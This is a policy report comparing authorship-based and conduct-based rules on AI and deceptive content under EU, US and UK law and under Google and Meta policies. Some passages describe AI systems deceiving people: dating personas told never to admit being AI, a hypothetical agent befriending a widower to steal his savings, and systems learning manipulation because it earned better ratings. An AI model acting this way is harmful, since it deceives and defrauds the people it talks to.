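Warning people about false or manipulative content can also make them distrust honest messages. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite work by Hoes and colleagues in which three strategies against misinformation all reduced belief in false information but also made people more suspicious of true information. The 2023 brief by Wittenberg and colleagues similarly cautions that teaching people to watch for deepfakes can lead them to dismiss real recordings. Training people to recognise manipulation tactics could have the same effect if they learned to distrust every deadline, including the one in a flood warning. Teaching them to check a deadline through an official channel should be safer.

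These studies also provide little evidence of how long any protection lasts. In the 2023 experiments, Wittenberg and colleagues measured belief after a short distraction task, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured attitudes right after the chat. Both teams note that labels or disclosures may lose their effect as people get used to them.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came closest to comparing the two kinds of warning, but their chatbot argued about policy and didn't ask for money. None of these experiments compared an AI label with a scam warning on the same payment request, or with training people to recognize manipulation tactics. Researchers could do this using the four versions of the parcel text. They could show each version with no warning, with an AI label, or, where the payment page is fake, with a warning about that page, then count how many people paid the genuine fee and how many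 paid the false one. Repeating the test a month later, with a group trained at the start, would show which kind of protection lasts.

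## Which test do laws and platform rules apply?

Since August 2026, EU law has required labels on some content because AI made it. Many other rules apply to content that deceives or harms people, whoever made it. These are conduct rules, because they depend on what someone does with the content. A request test is one kind of conduct rule, but others cover content that asks for nothing, such as an intimate picture published without consent. Some rules apply only to content that is both made by AI and harmful.

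| Rule | Does it require AI? | Does it require deception or harm? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, disclosure duties (Article 50) | Yes | No, though a deepfake must look authentic |
| EU AI Act, manipulation ban (Article 5) | Yes | Yes |
| US ruling on AI voices in automated calls | No, recordings count too | No, only a lack of consent |
| California's election-deepfake laws, now struck down | No, but digital creation or editing | Yes |
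| US rule on fake reviews | No | Yes |
| US Take It Down Act | No | Yes |
| UK Online Safety Act | No | Yes |
| Google Search's policy on mass-produced pages | No | Yes |
| Meta's "AI info" label | Yes | No |

### The EU's duty to disclose AI

The AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. Anthropic is a provider, and a newspaper that has Claude summarise council meetings is a deployer. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, gives them these duties over content:

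| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot or agent | Design it so that people know they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| Provider of a system that generates content | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Standard editing, or changes that don't substantially alter the input |
| Deployer that makes a deepfake | Tell the audience that AI made or altered it | A lighter duty for evident art, satire and fiction |
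| Deployer that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Tell readers that AI wrote or altered it | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that the transparency duties should reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, fraud and manipulation at scale, and help people make informed decisions. Most of these aims concern deception, but the duties apply even when there is no deception.

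The duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, but had to meet the other duties in August. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Commission and the member states' governments had wanted six extra months and the European Parliament three, so the four months were a late compromise. Nobody has to label content published before August, but a deployer that wrote a text with AI in July and published it in September must label it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

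The exemption for edited text applies only if someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance of the text, including its facts, and a named person or organisation takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Correcting the spelling isn't enough. The exemption lapses if an AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text. In the Commission's example, an AI-written storm warning that a weather service posts on social media needs a label unless a public official approved it before it was posted.

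For published text, then, the rule depends less on who wrote the words than on whether a person has checked them and takes responsibility for them. ICLR took a similar approach when it let reviewers use AI as long as they took responsibility for the result. The rule for published text spares readers a label on a sound article that a reporter drafted with AI, but it also means they can't assume that a person wrote an unlabelled article.

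Neither version of the parcel text would need a label, because a delivery notice doesn't inform the public about a matter of public interest. The text is also too short for the Code of Practice to require a watermark. Article 50 would do more about the 4,700 AI dating personas described earlier. If an app with such personas served people in the EU, its provider would have to design it so that users knew they were talking to an AI. The instruction never to admit this would be strong evidence of a violation.

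The guidelines also say that AI agents should disclose the person they are acting for. Someone deciding whether to pay an agent's invoice will usually find this information about the sender more useful than knowing that an AI sent it.

Private individuals have no labelling duty under Article 50, even if they make a deepfake and post it on social media. This seems to have been a late choice. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) described draft guidelines in June that still suggested an individual might have to disclose a public deepfake on a matter of public interest. The final version exempts personal use but treats any activity that regularly earns money as professional, so the duty applies even to criminals who make a living by deceiving people with cloned voices.

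Platforms that only carry other people's content aren't deployers either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve labels. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, provides for very large platforms and search engines to mark images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic, whatever technology produced them. If someone uses ordinary software to slow down a real recording so that a politician sounds drunk, the Digital Services Act can apply even though Article 50 doesn't.

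The clearest early effect of Article 50 has been on providers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises Politico's reporting that AI companies' efforts to identify their output had been largely voluntary before August, and lists Claude's watermark among the changes. Results are much weaker on the platforms where people see the content. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms had labelled only a third of the deepfakes that experts identified in the first weeks. Some of the unlabelled deepfakes may have been lawful, because some of the people who posted them may have been exempt.

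National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone can complain to them. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules mainly when one company provides both the model and the product built on it. This includes ChatGPT and Claude, which produce a large share of the text that Article 50 requires providers to mark.

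### The EU's ban on manipulation by AI

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices outright. Its ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator. The wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Someone breaks this ban only if all four of these conditions hold:

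1. They put an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

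The last three conditions resemble a request test, since they concern how a system pressures people and what it gets them to do. But the first condition limits the ban to AI. An AI agent that spends two months befriending a widower and then persuades him to put his savings into a fake investment platform would meet all four conditions. If a trafficked worker types the same messages by hand, Article 5 doesn't apply, and the police have to rely on ordinary fraud law.

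The ban is meant to protect people's autonomy. In its guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission says the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, since a system may learn to manipulate from its training data or because manipulation earned it better ratings. A chatbot that only gets facts wrong may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and taken reasonable precautions.

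A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* cites the guidelines' example of an AI system that targets older people with deceptive offers or scams. The parcel fraud is a harder case. Losing £1.45 is not significant harm, but losing a card number may be, and the scale of the harm counts too. It is also unclear whether a chatbot "deploys" deceptive techniques when it only drafts the text and a criminal sends it.

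The ban does not cover ordinary persuasion. A charity's chatbot may appeal to people's emotions if it is open about what it is doing and its information is accurate. Most political persuasion is probably allowed too. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political targeting can have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm. A chatbot that shifts thousands of people's views by ten points with dubious statistics may be lawful under Article 5, because it would be hard to show what harm each person suffered.

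The Commission regards disclosure as a way to reduce deception, but says that a labelled deepfake can still fall under the ban if it distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm. That is sensible, given the experiments in which people kept believing a confession they knew was a deepfake. Failing to disclose a deepfake can also count against the deployer, because it may itself be a deceptive technique.

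The ban on manipulation is largely untested. The Future of Privacy Forum had seen no enforcement action under the AI Act when it began its series on the prohibitions, and it considers the threshold high and partly subjective. The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. An authority has to show that the system's techniques were intended or likely to distort people's behaviour, though it doesn't have to prove that anyone's decision changed. It also has to show that significant harm followed or was likely.

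A newer ban is much more precise. Jarovsky (2026) reported on 2 December, in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, that Article 5 now also prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the rule if its system is meant to generate such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it from the system because adequate safeguards are missing. A deployer breaks the rule by using a system to generate such material.

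The ban on intimate images depends on consent and on what the picture shows, so nobody has to judge whether the picture manipulated anyone. But the ban still applies only when AI is involved. Cuatrecasas notes that the ban wasn't in the Commission's original proposal, and that the governments and the Parliament each added a version in March 2026. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) complained that lawmakers had added the new prohibitions "in a very rushed way" while weakening transparency elsewhere in the Act.

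### AI voices in automated calls

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. With some exceptions, that law forbids calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them. The FCC said it acted because criminals were using such voices to extort money, imitate celebrities and misinform voters.

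Under the ruling, an AI-voiced call is unlawful if the recipient hasn't consented, so a pharmacy can use an AI voice to remind patients who have agreed to such calls. The rule isn't specific to AI, since the 1991 law already covered recordings of real people. The ruling stops callers from arguing that a cloned voice is neither artificial nor recorded. The rule doesn't cover a live person imitating someone's voice.

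The FCC punished the New Hampshire calls under a different rule. It fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind them, $6 million for faking the number that appeared on voters' phones, which federal law forbids when the caller intends to defraud or cause harm. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, paid $1 million for failing to verify the caller's number properly. The FCC could have imposed both penalties even if a human impressionist had recorded the message. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges in June 2025.

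The ruling's legal force has also weakened. That same month, the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that district courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law in private lawsuits. A judge could therefore decide independently whether an AI voice is "artificial", though it would be hard to argue otherwise.

### California's laws on election deepfakes

California passed two laws on deceptive election content in September 2024. AB 2839 banned people from knowingly distributing certain deceptive audio and video about candidates, officials and voting in the months around an election. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content when users reported it. The legislature reasoned that convincing fakes could mislead voters shortly before an election, when there is little time to correct them.

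Both laws covered digitally created or altered material, whether or not it was made with AI, but only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a real recording and it was likely to cause a harm such as damaging a candidate's reputation or chances of election. Officials and courts would have had to decide which political videos were deceptive and how much damage they could do.

Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advert with an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the laws in court. In October 2024 the federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law allowed parody only with a disclaimer as large as the largest text in the video, which Kohls said would have filled his screen. In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws. He ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and that AB 2655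 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

Mills (2026), in *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation*, reports that by September 2026 federal courts had also struck down deepfake laws in California, Montana and Hawaii on First Amendment grounds. More than 30 state frameworks remained, and they were inconsistent with one another.

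California's ban failed because it made the government a judge of political speech, which is a danger of conduct rules. The required disclaimer failed too, because forcing speakers to add words to their message also restricts speech. A third California law, AB 2355, only requires political committees to say when they have used AI to create or substantially alter an advert, and it wasn't part of these lawsuits. A short disclosure in a paid advert is easier to defend than a ban, but the Kohls case shows that American courts don't automatically uphold labelling requirements.

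### Fake reviews

The FTC's rule on consumer reviews, in effect since October 2024, prohibits businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist, who never used the product or who misrepresent their experience of it. The FTC names AI-generated fake reviews as one example, but fake reviews written by people are just as unlawful. A customer who bought a kettle, liked it and had a chatbot write a review saying so has not broken the rule.

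Deceptive reviews were already illegal, but the FTC wanted a specific rule because a 2021 Supreme Court decision had made it harder to recover money from companies that deceive people. Breaking such a rule also carries a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. Businesses are liable only if they knew, or should have known, that a review was fake. In December 2025 the FTC warned ten companies that they might be breaking the rule. Warning letters are a modest result for the first year, and they don't show whether the number of fake reviews has fallen.

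The FTC has also reversed its position on acting against AI tools themselves. In 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could turn a few words into a detailed review, and obtained an order barring the company from offering this feature. In December 2025 it set the order aside, saying that its complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order burdened innovation. Honest customers could have used the feature too, but a company whose customers generate thousands of reviews a day has better evidence of fraud than any shopper, so leaving such tools alone also has a drawback.

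### Intimate images published without consent

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", which can be made with AI or any other software. The conditions for the two differ slightly, but a victim can ask a platform to remove an image without proving how it was made. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty.

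The American law and the EU's new ban cover different parts of the same problem. The American law applies to anyone who publishes the image, including an ex-partner with a genuine photograph, whom the AI Act wouldn't cover. The EU ban applies to the tool, so it can stop an app from producing the image. It also covers someone who makes such images for professional purposes but never publishes them.

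A fast removal duty can also be misused. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that platforms would delete lawful pictures, because they have only two days to check a complaint and risk a penalty if they leave up something they should have removed. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, which gives them more reason to delete. Knowing whether AI made the picture wouldn't help a moderator much, since the moderator mainly has to establish who is in it and whether that person agreed.

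### Ofcom and the Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including fraud, and to protect children from some legal content. Ofcom, the regulator, said in an open letter in November 2024 that the Act applies to AI-generated content shared by users in exactly the same way as to content made by people. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, and fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

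This approach has the advantage that Ofcom didn't need a new law when AI images spread. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised pictures of real people. Ofcom has also enforced rules that have little to do with how an image was made. In November 2025 it fined the company behind a "nudification" site £50,000 for failing to check its visitors' ages.

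The Act treats AI content like any other, which leaves a gap when no user shares it. The Act was designed for search engines and platforms where users see each other's content, so a chatbot that talks to one person at a time and doesn't search the web could fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The Act also doesn't cover ordinary text messages and emails, so Ofcom can't use it against the parcel text, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

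### Google's policy on mass-produced pages

Google Search used to have a rule against automatically generated spam. In March 2024 Google replaced it with a policy on "scaled content abuse", which covers publishing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. The policy applies whether software, people or both produced the pages. A site that pays freelancers to write 10,000 near-identical articles about parcel tracking breaks the policy, while a courier's single AI-written help page does not.

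Google explained that it had become less clear whether content was produced purely by automation. That problem has grown since. By Visokay and colleagues' estimate, a rule against AI text would now affect about a quarter of crawlable web pages, including many that AI only edited. Google reported in April 2024 that the new policies and its ranking changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. Google measured this itself, and the figure combines the effects of several changes, so it doesn't show how much the new wording achieved.

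The new policy is harder for website owners to apply to their own sites. They know whether they used AI, but Google decides whether their main purpose was to manipulate rankings. A small publisher who disagrees may have little chance of contesting the decision.

### Meta's policy on manipulated media

Meta changed its policy on manipulated media after a case about a video of President Biden. Someone had edited real footage of Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest so that he seemed to touch her inappropriately. Meta left the video on Facebook because the policy then covered only videos that AI had altered to make people appear to say things they hadn't said. This video was edited without AI, and it changed what Biden appeared to do rather than what he appeared to say.

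In February 2024 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the video didn't break the policy but called the policy "incoherent". Editing without AI is common and can be just as misleading. The Board recommended that Meta cover audio as well as video, cover actions as well as words, and stop distinguishing between methods of editing. It also recommended labelling manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it.

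Meta accepted most of this in April 2024. It stopped removing videos solely because AI had altered them, and added a more prominent label for digitally created or altered media that poses a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. Media can get that label even if it was made without AI. Meta's rules on fraud, voter interference and harassment still applied to all content.

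At the same time, Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on much more content, based on marks that AI tools leave in files and on users' disclosures. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching, and in July 2024 Meta changed it to "AI info". So Meta stopped removing content because it was made with AI, but relied more on AI use when deciding what to label.

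Meta's decision to keep misleading posts online also depended on others checking them. In 2024 it planned to show posts to fewer people when independent fact-checkers rated them false or altered. In January 2025 it said it would end the fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. A conduct rule works only if someone establishes the facts, which takes more work than reading a mark in a file.

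### The case for each kind of rule

Supporters of authorship rules can point out that relatively few companies provide the most widely used AI systems. A regulator can tell these companies to mark their output, then check that they have complied by generating a thousand images and running the detector on them. The regulator can act before anyone misuses the output, whereas fraud and defamation cases usually begin after the damage, and the culprit may be anonymous or abroad.

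This argument is convincing for providers but less so for deployers. Deployers are far more numerous, and their duties depend on judgements about what would look authentic, what counts as satire and what the public has an interest in. Garina notes that several of these concepts have no clear criteria and will have to be settled case by case. Criminals can use open models that don't mark their output, so most of the burden of compliance falls on people who weren't going to deceive anyone.

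Authorship rules also seem to avoid the need to judge speech. An official who requires a label on every AI-generated video doesn't have to decide whether its message is true, and so has less opportunity to favour one party. This is a serious advantage in politics, where a government with the power to punish "deception" may use that power against its critics. But the advantage shrinks when the rule exempts harmless cases. Article 50 exempts reviewed text, for example, so someone has to decide whether the review was good enough. Without such exceptions, the rule would require a label even on text in which AI had only corrected a comma.

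Conduct rules have the advantage of targeting the wrongful act itself. A rule about AI would miss the edited Biden video, the hired reviewer and the ex-partner with a real photograph, and it could sometimes cover a clerk who uses AI to polish a customs notice. Conduct rules also last longer, because lawmakers don't have to redefine AI whenever editing software changes. The American rule on faked caller numbers was older than voice cloning and still produced the largest penalty in the New Hampshire case.

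Violations of conduct rules can be hard to prove. To enforce Article 5's ban on manipulation, an authority has to show that a technique was meant or likely to impair people's decisions and that significant harm was likely. California's laws would have required similar judgements during an election. The conduct rules that avoid this problem name a specific act. It is much easier to establish that a reviewer doesn't exist, that a caller faked a number or that a woman never agreed to the publication of a picture than to establish that a video unfairly changed how people voted.
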